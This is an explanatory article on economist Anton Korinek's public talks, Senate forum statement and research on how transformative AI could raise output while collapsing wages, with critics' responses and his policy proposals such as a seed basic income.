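# Anton Korinek's interviews, podcasts and policy testimony on AI and the economy

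## Who is Anton Korinek, and where has he spoken about AI and the economy?

Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia (UVA) who studies how artificial intelligence may affect growth, wages and the distribution of income. He argues that machines may come to do most of the work people now do, and that governments should prepare for this before they know whether it will happen. He has made this argument to US senators, central bankers, other economists and podcast audiences. In 2026 he also took a research post at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models.

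Korinek grew up in Austria, where as a teenager he taught himself programming and studied neural networks, the loosely brain-inspired programs behind today's AI. In *Anton Korinek*, an interview with Sablik (2025) for the Richmond Fed's magazine *Econ Focus*, he said he chose economics over the natural sciences because it applies scientific tools to questions that matter to society. He earned a doctorate at Columbia in 2007 and worked at Johns Hopkins and the University of Maryland. His early research dealt with preventing financial crises and regulating the flow of capital into and out of emerging economies, according to the biography in Brookings' *Anton Korinek*.

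That background still influences how he talks about AI. In The Ringer's *How Superintelligent AI Could Upend Work and Politics* (2025), the podcaster Derek Thompson asked him whether the AI building boom reminded him of the dot-com and housing booms. Korinek said it felt very much like them and that he would once have called it a bubble, but that he expects AI to matter more in the medium term than any earlier invention.

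Korinek turned to AI around 2015. Progress in neural networks had sped up in the early 2010s, and he reasoned that if the brain is a very complicated neural network, artificial ones might eventually do whatever a brain does. The birth of his first child that year made the question personal, since he thought very powerful AI would almost certainly arrive within his daughter's lifetime. Before he joined UVA in 2018, he warned his future colleagues that he was changing fields, according to *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) on the university's research news site.

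Korinek had a second shock in September 2022, when he saw a demonstration of a modern chatbot. He told Sablik that he then had to decide how to spend the time left before machines could do better research than he could. He chose to work on the economics of advanced AI and on a regularly updated guide that shows other economists what the tools can do. In his San Francisco Fed talk, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek (2025) described giving one of OpenAI's models a tedious derivation, which it finished in 53 seconds. His co-author distrusted the answer and spent about two and a half hours reaching the same one by hand.

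Alongside his university post, Korinek has worked with policy institutes. By January 2021 he was a research affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and by late 2023 he led the centre's work on the economics of AI. By April 2024 he was also a nonresident fellow at Brookings, the Washington think tank. In August 2025 he launched the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative (EconTAI) at UVA.

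### The terms he uses

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do all the cognitive work people can do, meaning work done with the mind alone. OpenAI instead defines AGI as a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Korinek pointed out to Sablik that much valuable work is physical, so a machine that met this standard would need advanced robotics too. In Clearer Thinking's *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Korinek said purely cognitive work makes up only 10 to 20 percent of the economy, depending on how one measures it.

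Transformative AI is a broader idea than AGI, defined by its effects rather than its abilities. It means AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. AGI would qualify, but so would a collection of powerful, specialized systems. Korinek does not always distinguish the two terms. At the San Francisco Fed he treated them as roughly the same, and in a later lecture, which its hosts transcribed on the web forum LessWrong as *The Economics of Transformative AI*, he called them "close substitutes". Comparing his forecasts therefore requires checking which one he means.

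The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers. Korinek usually puts it at about two-thirds, though *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from 60 percent. The rest goes to capital, which in his accounting includes AI systems and robots as well as machines, factories and vehicles.

Pay can rise even if labor's share of income falls. Korinek told Greenberg he would be happy with a future in which workers received a smaller share but were five times richer in 20 years. If the labor share fell by half, the economy would have to grow tenfold for the same number of workers to earn five times as much.

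Productivity is how much output the economy gets from given inputs. Korinek's example is a consultant who charges $100,000 for a study that an AI could produce for $5,000, a twentyfold gain. Technologists tend to talk about falling costs and economists about rising productivity, but both describe the same change, because when the cost of something halves, the same money buys twice as much of it.

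The last pair of terms matters most to his argument. A machine complements workers if it makes their labor more valuable, and substitutes for them if it does their work instead. For example, if machines made nearly everything but a person had to approve each item before anyone could use it, that approval would be extremely valuable, because the items would be worthless without it. But Korinek thinks a call center where AI handles the routine calls and passes only its failures to a person could need 90 percent fewer agents, even though the AI still makes mistakes.

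Many real jobs fall between these cases. Greenberg asked Korinek about an AI that took over a tenth of a doctor's tasks and made diagnoses far more accurate. He agreed that demand for doctors might then rise, but he would not count on it, since few people would go for a second annual physical just because the first had improved.

### Where he has spoken

Korinek was discussing the possibility of machines that outperform people at almost everything well before ChatGPT appeared. On January 20, 2021, he hosted a GovAI webinar, *David Autor, Katya Klinova & Ioana Marinescu on the Work of the Future*, where Autor, an MIT economist, presented a report on automation and jobs. Korinek praised the report as a guide to perhaps the next decade. He then suggested that within a few decades AI might surpass people in substantially all domains, and that employers might then have no more use for human workers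 than transport has for horses. Autor said he had not come prepared for that question and promised to return to it.

The most prominent of his policy appearances came on November 1, 2023, when he took part in the Senate's AI Insight Forum. His written statement was Korinek (2023), in *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*. UVA and Brookings both describe this as testimony, which is fair as long as nobody pictures a committee hearing. Another participant, writing in ITIF's *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With in the US Senate AI Insight* (2023), called it a bipartisan listening session, led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators. (ITIF is a technology policy think tank, and its speaker told the senators that job losses from AI would be very manageable.)

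Korinek's role varies between events, which affects how much of a transcript reflects his own views. He moderated Brookings' *Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), where the panelists included Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who expects far smaller effects from AI than Korinek does. Two months later, he was a guest on *Anton Korinek on Automating Work and the Economics of an Intelligence Explosion* (2024), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology.

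In late 2025, a week before his conversation with Thompson came out, Korinek joined two other economists on the law and policy podcast Scaling Laws for *The AI Economy and You* (2025). He was also on the draft program for a December workshop in San Diego on the world after AGI, which the organizers announced in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* (2025). The LessWrong transcript comes from that workshop. A week later he chaired a session on technological advances at an International Monetary Fund conference, according to the IMF's program (2025). In June 2026 he gave the keynote at a monetary policy conference (Bank of England, *Transformative artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2026).

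| Date | Host | Format | His role | Affiliation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2021 | GovAI | Webinar | Host | UVA; Centre for the Governance of AI |
| November 1, 2023 | US Senate AI Insight Forum | Listening session | Witness | UVA; Centre for the Governance of AI |
| April 25, 2024 | Brookings | Webinar | Moderator | UVA; Brookings |
| June 21, 2024 | Future of Life Institute | Podcast | Guest | UVA; Brookings |
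| April 22, 2025 | San Francisco Fed | Talk and discussion | Lecturer | UVA |
| September 2025 | Richmond Fed | Magazine interview | Interviewee | UVA; Anthropic council by publication |
| November 11, 2025 | Scaling Laws | Podcast | Guest | UVA; Anthropic council |
| November 18, 2025 | The Ringer, *Plain English* | Podcast | Guest | UVA; Anthropic council |
| December 3, 2025 | Post-AGI workshop | Lecture | Lecturer | UVA; Brookings; Anthropic council |
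| December 10, 2025 | IMF | Conference session | Moderator | UVA; Anthropic council |
| April 10, 2026 (published) | Clearer Thinking | Podcast | Guest | UVA; Anthropic post already announced |
| June 23, 2026 | Bank of England | Conference keynote | Lecturer | UVA; Anthropic Institute |
| September 14, 2026 (published) | UVA Research News | Interview | Interviewee | UVA; Anthropic |

### His ties to Anthropic

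Korinek's first formal link to Anthropic was a seat on its Economic Advisory Council. In November 2025, Scaling Laws introduced him as newly appointed to the council. In March 2026, Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute, its arm for studying how powerful AI affects society, and named Korinek among the founding hires. He was to take leave from UVA and lead an effort on how transformative AI could reshape economic activity. By September he was first author of a working paper from the Institute, and Cole described him as heading Anthropic's research on transformative AI while still co-directing EconTAI.

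Audiences have not always learned of these ties. Clearer Thinking published its episode in April 2026 with a biography that lists the council seat but not the new job, and neither man mentions the job in the conversation. The podcast gives no recording date, so the biography may have been accurate when they spoke. Even so, a listener who knew about the job might have heard parts of the conversation a little differently, because Greenberg spoke warmly of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the two discussed whether AI companies could keep persuading investors to fund them.

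The conference program for Korinek's Bank of England keynote lists only his university, but in his slides, *Transformative AI*, Korinek (2026) gave the Anthropic Institute as an affiliation and said that the views were his own and based on research he had done at UVA. Hosts often write their guests' billing, so he may not be responsible for an omission on a program or podcast page.

In November 2025, Thompson asked Korinek why anyone should believe the forecasts of AI executives, whose companies spend billions more than they earn and have to convince investors that they are building something enormous. Korinek replied that AGI was still a bet, but gave three reasons to take it seriously: AI has improved predictably with more computing power, his own tests kept surprising him, and the human brain shows that a neural network can be generally intelligent. None of these reasons depends on trusting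 an executive. Thompson was not asking about Korinek himself, but the question applies to him too. Korinek told Sablik that his best guess was that the labs' public timelines were "not too wrong", and a professor's endorsement has some value to a company whose funding depends on such timelines. The Ringer's episode page identifies Korinek only with UVA.

The job may also make him better informed. Anthropic says the Institute can draw on information that only the builders of the most advanced systems have. But outsiders may be unable to check a forecast that relies on that information.

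The dates are strong evidence that Korinek did not get his opinions from Anthropic. He made his remark about horses in January 2021, when the company barely existed, and his Senate statement came two years before he joined the council. By April 2025 he had told the San Francisco Fed that labor could stop being scarce, that wages could collapse under AGI, and that governments might want a small basic income system ready to expand. He has continued to criticize the industry since joining the council. At the December workshop, he objected that a handful of executives were deciding for all of humanity, and that they could keep much of the gain if they succeed while everyone bears the consequences if they fail. He has also suggested that governments may eventually have to tax the capital behind AI systems, which would be unlikely to benefit his employer.

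The dates of his newer work do not establish its independence from Anthropic in the same way. He previewed his research on whether automated AI research could set off explosive growth at the December workshop, before he changed jobs, and the paper came out in May 2026, after the move. The scenarios paper of September 2026 was Anthropic Institute work from the start, although it states that the views are the authors' own and thanks Acemoglu and Autor, among others, for comments on an earlier version.

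## Why does he think AI could make the economy richer and workers poorer?

Korinek expects machines that can do people's work to make the economy richer and put wages at risk. A shortage of workers limits how much the economy can produce, so these machines would let it produce far more. But the shortage also makes workers valuable, and the machines would end it.

### From scarce land to scarce labor

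Korinek starts with the bottleneck, the scarce input that limits output and therefore earns a high price. Before the Industrial Revolution, the bottleneck was land. An extra worker added almost nothing to output because there was no extra land to work. Whenever farms produced more food, the population grew until the average person was back at subsistence.

The Industrial Revolution reversed this. Factories could produce machines much faster than the population grew, so the workers needed to operate them became the bottleneck. Over two centuries, pay in advanced countries rose about twentyfold. But Korinek told Clearer Thinking that after machines displaced artisan spinners and weavers, their families took more than a generation to find better-paid work.

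Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, writes the history as three production functions, which are formulas for how much an economy can make from its inputs:

- Before industry: Y = A·F(T, L)
- Since the Industrial Revolution: Y = A·F(K, L)
- With AGI and capable robots: Y = A·F(K, L + M)

Y is output, A is the level of technology, T is land, L is human labor and K is ordinary capital. M stands for machines that can do human work. The argument depends on the plus sign in the last formula, which means that a unit of machine work can replace a unit of human work anywhere in the economy. The supply of labor then no longer depends on the number of people, because companies can increase it by building another server farm or robot.

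The formula holds only if robots can do physical work too, and Korinek assumes they will be able to soon after AGI arrives. If robots lag, he expects physical workers to gain for a while. In a podcast that UVA's Darden School of Business wrote up, he explained that machines took over much of the economy's physical work in the industrial era, which made cognitive skills scarcer and education more valuable. AI that automated cognitive work would instead make physical work scarce, giving companies a huge incentive to build better robots.

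### Three effects on wages

In his lectures, Korinek distinguishes three ways AI affects pay. Better technology raises wages by making everyone more productive. More capital also raises them, because a worker with better equipment can produce more. Automation lowers them, because it lets employers use machines instead of people. On the Center for AI Policy's podcast in December 2024, he called the contest between higher productivity and displacement a "horse race".

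Automation hurts workers so much because their wages tend toward the cost of a machine that can do the same job. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour and new software can do the same work for $10. Employers that keep paying $30 will lose business to rivals that don't, so the bookkeeper must accept about $10 or find other work. If the software gets cheaper, the wage a bookkeeper can ask for falls too.

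Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, so even if machines are better at every task, both sides gain when each specializes in what it does relatively best. Korinek accepts this but says it doesn't determine how much people will earn from the trade. He points out that horses still have a comparative advantage over humans in some things, yet the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value.

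This answers the claim that comparative advantage guarantees good wages, but it doesn't show that wages must fall. After discussing a paper on AGI by the economist Pascual Restrepo, one host of the economics podcast Justified Posteriors was still undecided about wages. He thought real wages could rise even as labor's share of income collapsed, if growing computing power made the economy richer and people still paid each other for work they wanted a human to do.

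Cheaper goods would not necessarily protect workers either, because wages could fall further than the prices of the things workers buy. Korinek suggests that computers, robots and human labor could all become cheaper relative to housing, energy and food, which depend on resources whose supply is harder to increase. Workers could then struggle to pay rent even if they could afford plenty of software.

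His radiologist example shows how the damage could spread beyond automated jobs. He and Greenberg imagined an AI that could do everything a radiologist does. They also had to assume that the law allowed it, someone else took on the legal liability, and patients didn't mind. Hospitals would then replace their radiologists over a few years, and almost 20 years of education would lose its market value. Many radiologists would probably move into general practice, which they could enter without repeating medical school. But the number of patients would not have grown to match, so the newcomers would push down pay for general practitioners, whose own work no machine could do, and patients might get cheaper appointments.

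How far pay fell would depend on how many specialists arrived compared with the number of doctors already there. One small profession losing work might barely affect related professions, but many white-collar professions losing work at once could affect almost everyone. Korinek also mentioned that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said about a decade ago that medical schools should stop training radiologists, yet hospitals still need them.

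Korinek cites American blue-collar workers as evidence that automation can hold down pay for a long time. He says their real wages fell for several decades while the economy more than doubled. He told the Center for AI Policy that white-collar workers may see something similar over the next five or ten years. He blamed the blue-collar decline mainly on automation but also on globalization, which he was willing to count as a kind of technology because it depended on shipping and modern logistics. Globalization's role weakens the comparison, since competing with workers abroad is different from competing with a machine.

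### Why wages might rise and then collapse

Together, the three effects could make early automation look harmless. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all human work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. As AI improves, machines take over harder and harder tasks. The available capital becomes scarcer because it has to cover more tasks, while labor becomes less scarce as workers crowd into the tasks that remain.

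Wages rise at first because machines make the work that only people can do more valuable. But labor stops being scarce when the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labor, both measured by how much work they can do. Beyond that point, there isn't enough human-only work to occupy everyone, so some people have to do tasks that machines can also do, and a unit of labor earns no more than a unit of capital.

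Korinek often shows a version in which wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks and then plunge. That figure comes from assuming that there is ten times as much capital as labor and that tasks are poor substitutes for each other. With equal amounts of capital and labor and somewhat better substitutes, wages start to fall when machines can do a much smaller share of tasks. The table shows wages and output in both cases, calculated from Korinek and Suh's formulas and measured relative to an economy in which machines do nothing.

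| | Equal capital and labor | Ten times as much capital |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of substitution between tasks (elasticity) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Automated share of tasks when wages peak | about 29% | about 82% |
| Wage at its peak | 1.5 times | 6.8 times |
| Automated share when labor stops being scarce | 50% | about 91% |
| Wage from then on | 1 times | 1 times |
| Output from then on | 2 times | 11 times |
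| Labor's share of income from then on | 50% | about 9% |

In the right-hand column, the economy is much richer but the wage falls by about 85 percent. That wage is no lower than it would be without any automation, but this would comfort few people, because much of what workers earn today is already due to machines.

Both columns hold the amount of capital fixed, so neither is a forecast. In reality, automation would make investment more profitable, and the extra capital would support wages for longer. In the full model, the outcome depends mostly on which tasks machines still can't do. Wages can rise forever if enough tasks always remain too hard for machines, but if machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse however much people save and invest.

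Three months after the paper came out, Korinek discussed many of the same topics in an episode with Gus Docker of the Future of Life Institute. According to the institute's chapter list, the episode opens with almost 15 minutes on automation and wages, then covers how complex tasks are for people and for machines. The next topic is Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy. Korinek and Suh use the paradox to explain why they rank tasks by computation instead of human effort. Arithmetic is trivial for a computer, while seeing and walking take an enormous amount of processing. The later chapters cover career changes, the economics of an intelligence explosion, the lump of labor fallacy, "an industry for nostalgia", universal basic income and competition among AI companies.

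### Is this the lump of labor fallacy?

The lump of labor fallacy is the belief that an economy has only a fixed amount of work, so every job a machine takes is lost for good. Economists have argued against it for two centuries, because new kinds of work kept appearing. Korinek told Sablik that economists have fought this fallacy for so long that they now find it hard to recognize a different reason to worry.

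Korinek's argument is about how much employers will pay for human work. He doesn't claim that the world will run out of jobs. If wages can fall far enough, employers will find something for almost anyone to do. But on the Center for AI Policy's podcast, he said people would hardly be satisfied with plenty of jobs that paid a dollar an hour.

The stronger version of the objection is that new jobs could keep wages high, as they have before. Korinek replies that new jobs recombine abilities people already have. Korinek and Suh cite prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI systems, which consists of deciding what you want, writing a request, reading the result, judging it and perhaps trying again. In the past, displaced workers could always move to work that only people could do, but a machine that already had all these abilities could do this new job as soon as someone invented it.

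The argument holds if machines have every human ability, which Korinek acknowledges is true "by definition" of AGI. It tells us little about an AI that can do 95 percent of what people can, because the new jobs might draw on the other 5 percent. The economist Ben Jones expects they will. In an article from Kellogg School of Management (2026), he argues that automation creates bottlenecks that only people can solve, and that solving them determines how fast the economy grows and pays the most. Korinek's model gives the same result when enough human-only tasks remain, so he and Jones disagree mainly about whether enough will remain.

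The idea that jobs are just bundles of abilities also leaves out that customers sometimes care who does the work. A robot may be able to perform every movement in a ballet, but it still isn't a human dancer. New jobs could depend on having a human do the work as easily as old ones could.

### The jobs people might keep

Korinek accepts this point and lists several kinds of work that could survive AGI. Some parents will want a person to look after their children, and some patients will want a therapist who knows what suffering feels like. Soccer fans may keep watching human teams even if robots can beat them. Many believers will want human clergy, and someone will have to decide whether AI systems are behaving as people wish. He expects other jobs to last only for a while, because companies are slow to adopt machines, because some skills are not written down, or because customers still insist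 on a human or the law requires one. Doctors and lawyers might become a "human veneer", passing on an AI's advice to clients who don't yet trust it.

Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society chooses to reserve for people, such as priests and judges. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines can do everything. The economist Daniel Susskind argues in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that there are "moral limits" to automation, because some tasks might require a person's moral judgment.

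Korinek told Greenberg that he hopes for something like the case in which a person must approve whatever the machines make. But his own model suggests that a human-only task protects general wages only if it employs enough people. If approving all the world's output took only a few thousand people, everyone else would compete for those jobs and drive down the pay, unless the work required a rare skill or a license. In the model, wages fall even while some tasks still need people. Korinek expects demand for human work to shrink over time, as machines improve and younger customers grow used to them.

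### A slump before the boom

Workers could also suffer before AI has made the economy much richer. Korinek told Clearer Thinking that companies now mostly make what ordinary earners buy. If many people lost their jobs at about the same time, they would spend less, and even businesses that had never used AI would lose customers. Companies could eventually switch to making what the new owners of wealth wanted, but that would take time. The result might be a recession, much like the one Citrini Research described in a report on white-collar job losses.

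He called this a real concern but would not predict it, because nobody knows whether the job losses or the productivity gains will come first. The subject also came up in his *Plain English* interview with Thompson. The Ringer's description mentions policies to prevent an "AGI Great Depression", robots, "quiet" and "loud" AGI, and Baumol's cost disease. Baumol's cost disease means that services such as teaching tend to become more expensive when productivity rises elsewhere, because schools must compete for workers with industries that can pay more.

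### How growth could feed on itself

Korinek argues that AI could make the economy richer because machines could make more machines. Today, a company that keeps adding equipment eventually runs out of people to operate it, so each new machine adds less than the one before. If machines can also operate the equipment, this limit disappears. In Korinek and Suh's model, output becomes A(K + L), where A is productivity, K is machines and L is labor. Once machines greatly outnumber people, doubling the machines almost doubles output. A society that reinvests enough of its output can then keep growing quickly without new inventions.

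Korinek described three more feedback loops to Greenberg. AI can do research that improves technology in general, so the same resources produce more. It can write better AI software, which gets more intelligence out of each chip and can then help write the next version. It can also design better chips, which run more of the software that designs chips. Each loop speeds up the others. With all of them running, growth could keep accelerating, which economists call a growth explosion.

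Automating innovation could also help workers. In Korinek and Suh's model, it speeds up progress, which raises the returns to every input, including labor. But if growth is held back by a shortage of a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, the outlook for wages gets worse.

Korinek concedes that even brilliant software couldn't automate most production without robots, because so little of the economy is purely cognitive. But he told Sablik that people may be underestimating how fast robotics is improving. Money could also run short, because spending on training the top AI systems has roughly tripled every year and can't exceed the size of the economy. If that happened before AI could improve itself, he thinks progress might slow for quite a few years.

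Korinek considers diminishing returns to intelligence the strongest argument against a growth explosion. A mind far smarter than any person might solve some problems only a little better, at a much higher cost. Greenberg was doubtful, since Einstein alone greatly advanced physics, and Korinek shared that intuition. But Greenberg also pointed out that many species have stayed at about the same level of intelligence for millions of years, which might not have happened if being smarter were always an advantage. Neither example settles much. Einstein shows that intelligence can be very valuable within the human range, but the argument is about intelligence above it.

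### Where Acemoglu and Susskind disagreed

At the Brookings webinar in April 2024, Korinek discussed the future of work with Acemoglu and Susskind, who worry about it for different reasons. Acemoglu said AI's effect on workers depends on what people choose to build. Companies could make tools that help teachers spot what a student has misunderstood, or help nurses and electricians handle harder problems, but he said the industry was obsessed with AGI and cutting labor costs instead.

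Susskind was more willing to imagine a world without enough work. For now, he said, the jobs exist, but people may lack the skills for them, live in the wrong place, or refuse work that doesn't fit their idea of who they are. Later in the century, there might be too little demand for human labor.

Korinek asked them whether society could steer AI in a direction that helps workers. Susskind liked the idea but doubted that anyone could tell in advance which tools would help. A system built to help doctors judge whether a freckle is cancerous might become so good that the doctor only gets in the way. He also thought the politics would be hard, as they have been with climate change. Acemoglu took the climate comparison as a reason for hope. He said governments wasted some money on clean energy, but warming would be much worse if they had not tried.

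The two economists' disagreement matters for Korinek's argument because he takes the advance of automation as given in his model. If Acemoglu is right, people can slow or redirect it, but if Susskind is right, even tools meant to be helpful may end up replacing workers.

Acemoglu also doubted the promised growth. When Korinek asked whether AI would speed up scientific discovery, Acemoglu said he wouldn't count on it. He saw no chance that AI at its level in early 2024 could make a breakthrough on its own, and he noted that Americans were filing far more patents than in 1980 while productivity grew unusually slowly. Korinek had said earlier that AI tools made him 15 or 20 percent more productive, and Acemoglu suggested 5 percent instead.

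Korinek also asked about planning for several possible futures. Acemoglu supported the idea on the condition that technology leaders state their predictions openly and agree to accept regulation, new competitors or a wealth tax if they are wrong. Susskind said this planning exposes gaps in what we know, such as whether people need jobs to find meaning.

In closing, Korinek said he would be glad if his children and grandchildren did not have to work as hard as earlier generations, as long as everyone shared in what the machines produced.

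## What did he ask of the US Senate, and what has he advised governments since?

In his statement to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum in November 2023, Korinek asked Congress to prepare for several possible futures, including one in which AI could do all cognitive work within five years. He wanted a commission to study how each future would affect workers, and a detailed plan for changing taxes and benefits if machines replaced them. In 2026, members of both houses proposed a bill to create a similar commission, but there was no sign by December that either house had passed it.

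### How the forum worked

Schumer and his co-hosts, rather than a committee, ran the AI Insight Forum, a series of sessions held in 2023 to teach their colleagues about AI. The third session was on the workforce. Committee hearings are usually public, but the organizers kept the press and public out of the forum, so the written statements are the main record of what the guests argued. The guests included union representatives and academics. Hendrick's *Addressing the US Senate, UVA Darden Professor Urges Scenario Planning* also lists senior leaders from Mastercard, Indeed, Microsoft and Accenture.

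Governments were meeting in Britain that day for the AI Safety Summit. Korinek told the senators that making AI safe was important but not enough, because its effect on workers would be one of the greatest challenges for the political system in the coming years.

### What he told the senators

Korinek began with what he called a new era of cognitive automation. While machines were mainly taking over physical tasks, economists had advised people to get more education, and those who did earned more. Now that AI could do cognitive tasks, he said, the people who had followed this advice, such as computer programmers, were the most exposed.

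He then said that the computing power used to train the leading AI systems had been quadrupling every year, while better algorithms got more out of each unit of computing power. Together, these trends had multiplied effective computing power by about ten every year for a decade. Korinek expected this growth to continue for at least several more years but said nobody knew what abilities the systems would gain as a result.

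Korinek described workers as being in a "honeymoon period". AI made many of them more productive, few had lost their jobs, and companies were still working out how to use it. He thought this period might last for some time and even spread the gains widely. But AI companies kept releasing more capable systems, and AI could abruptly go from mostly helping workers to mostly replacing them.

Korinek thought that experts disagreed too much for Congress to bet on one forecast, so he offered three scenarios.

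| Scenario | What happens to AI | What happens to workers | What governments should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | It develops like the steam engine or electricity | Machines take over some tasks and create new opportunities | Train workers and regulate new harms, such as excessive surveillance |
| Baseline | It can do all work tasks in 20 years | Work is fundamentally disrupted while growth speeds up | Find new ways to distribute income |
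| Aggressive | It can do all cognitive work within 5 years | The disruption is starkest, and white-collar workers lose jobs much faster than blue-collar workers | Find new ways to distribute income |

He gave each of the three scenarios a probability of at least 10 percent and said he was highly uncertain. That leaves 70 percent unassigned, so he could have thought AGI within five years was anywhere from 10 to 80 percent likely. But the minimums were enough for his purpose, because even a 10 percent chance that most people's labor will lose its value within five years gives a government good reason to make a plan.

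### A very small basic income

Korinek warned that AGI would probably cause mass impoverishment unless people had a source of income other than work. That source could be a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone, or universal basic capital, which would give everyone a share of the economy's assets.

He opposed a large UBI at the time because existing benefits did a better job of getting money to the people who needed it, and cost less. On the Center for AI Policy's podcast a year later, he added that the economy still needed people to work because they were much better than AI at many things.

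He instead proposed a "seed UBI", which would pay everyone a token amount, perhaps a few dollars a month. Its purpose was to set up a system that could reach every American, with rules for raising the payments automatically if AI displaced labor. The government could also use the system in a recession, a natural disaster or a national security emergency.

The podcast's host, Jakub Kraus, asked why the government couldn't build this in a few months when it became necessary. Korinek pointed to the Covid relief programs. Some people received unemployment benefits unrelated to their earlier pay, which discouraged them from going back to work, and the government sent many checks to people who had died. He estimated that passing a law would take at least several months, and setting up the program inside an existing agency about another year. Kraus suggested that starting small would also expose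 fraud and double payments while the losses were still small. Korinek agreed, and said Congress would have to settle hard questions such as who qualifies and from what age.

Funding the payments may be harder than setting up the system to deliver them. The United States has roughly 260 million adults, so paying each one $5 a month would cost about $16 billion a year. Paying them $1,000 a month would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, more than half of what the federal government now collects. Congress would have to find that money while revenue from wage taxes was shrinking.

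Korinek also left open exactly what would trigger the larger payments. He suggested basing them on economic developments, productivity growth and the pace of automation. The choice of trigger matters because he expects most displaced workers to take other jobs at lower pay. Unemployment could then stay low while wages collapsed, and a payment tied to the unemployment rate might never increase.

### His two recommendations

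Neither of Korinek's formal recommendations asked Congress to start paying a seed UBI. The first was a commission of AI experts, who would lay out the scenarios, and economists, who would work out the consequences. It would have four tasks:

- Estimate how each scenario would affect the workforce and the distribution of income.
- Judge how well existing benefits would protect workers in each one.
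- Work out how to reform the tax code and the safety net, including unemployment insurance, Social Security, Medicare, Medicaid, food assistance and the tax credit for low earners.
- Find ways to raise enough tax revenue if labor becomes less important.

His second recommendation was that the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services write an operational plan within 12 months, so that Congress would have one ready if it ever needed one. They would identify the laws and regulations that had to change and work out who would be eligible for payments and how to deliver and fund them. They would also design rules for adjusting benefits as automation advanced.

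### The economists who disagreed

Robert Atkinson, the president of ITIF, also spoke at the forum. Afterward, in ITIF's *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With*, he listed claims he had heard there without naming who made them. At least two resemble Korinek's.

Atkinson answered the claim that AGI could arrive in five years by quoting the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who compared such predictions to seeing a more efficient car engine and concluding that warp drives were around the corner. The comparison is vivid but gives little reason to doubt the claim. Korinek had also given AGI in five years a probability of at least 10 percent rather than predicting it, so Atkinson would have to show that the chance was too small to plan for.

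The other claim was that automation lowers wages. Atkinson had heard a panelist argue that if companies use capital to eliminate work, the price of labor will fall below the price of capital. He replied that labor markets, not employers, set wages, and that if he halved his policy analysts' pay, they would all leave for Brookings or the American Enterprise Institute.

Atkinson's reply doesn't answer Korinek's argument, which was also about market wages, though it does answer anyone who thinks employers can pay whatever they like. Atkinson's analysts are protected now because Brookings and AEI would pay more for their work. If software could do the same work for half the cost, Brookings and AEI could buy it too, and the analysts would have nowhere better to go. Competition between employers protects a worker's pay only if some employer still needs a person. Atkinson's doubts about AGI would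 answer Korinek's argument if they were right.

Atkinson's historical evidence is stronger. Inequality in the United States fell in the 1950s and 1960s, when automation was raising productivity fastest, and grew after 1980, when productivity rose less than half as fast. This weakens Korinek's claim that automation is to blame for most of what happened to blue-collar workers. But we can't infer from it how a machine that could do every job would affect wages, since no such machine existed in either period.

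Michael Strain, an economist at AEI, told the same forum that fears of technological unemployment were "overblown". Strain (2023) argued that technology lets workers produce more per hour, so companies compete harder to hire them and wages rise. Workers then spend more, which creates demand for more workers. He pointed out that unemployment had shown no upward trend over five decades in which the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone were introduced.

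Strain did not think the change would be painless. In 1970, American jobs were spread fairly evenly across low-, middle- and high-wage occupations, but by the middle of the 2010s only about a quarter were in the middle. He blamed this mostly on computers and robots. But he found that more households had moved up into six-figure incomes, adjusted for inflation. He also cited research by Autor and three colleagues, who found that 60 percent of the jobs people held in 2018 had not existed in 1940.

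Korinek accepts most of this history. He disagrees with Strain's first step, because a technology that can do all of a worker's tasks doesn't necessarily make the worker more valuable to a company. Strain's unemployment figures also can't rule out Korinek's main worry, falling pay. Strain's income figures are more relevant, and they suggest that earlier waves of automation left most households better off.

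The two men also disagree about what work is for. Strain asked the senators to start from the principle that "work is good" and to encourage people to take part in economic life. Korinek told them that work is a means to an end, and that people could live more fulfilling lives if technology gave them a decent income without work. On the podcast, he compared this future to retirement. He said unemployment makes people miserable partly because everyone around them has a job, but retirees are on average much happier than they were when they worked, and others think they deserve their leisure.

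### His advice since 2023

Some of Korinek's later advice was for the next few years. He told the podcast that the government should teach people to use AI, because it is easy to learn and employers need people who can. He was less sure about building more housing in cities. Economists had recommended it so that people in declining rural areas could move to where the jobs were, but he expected many of the workers displaced this time to be in cities already.

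At the San Francisco Fed in April 2025, Korinek said central banks would have to rethink how they judge the state of the economy. They watch unemployment because it usually shows how much more the economy can produce. When few people are looking for work, companies have trouble expanding, and extra spending tends to push up prices. If machines did most of the production, data centers and factories could be running at full capacity while millions of people had no work. A central bank that cut interest rates to help those people might mostly cause inflation. Korinek said other indicators might be needed but did not propose a specific one.

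He also warned that productivity statistics would capture AI's benefits "very badly". Statisticians often value cognitive work by what employers pay for it, and his own salary had not risen when AI made him more productive.

Korinek's tax advice addresses the question he left to the commission in 2023. Governments now get most of their revenue from taxing labor, and *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), by Korinek and Lockwood, examines what should replace those taxes. At the December 2025 workshop on the post-AGI economy, Korinek summarized the paper's argument that governments should first shift to taxing consumption and eventually tax the accumulation of AI capital.

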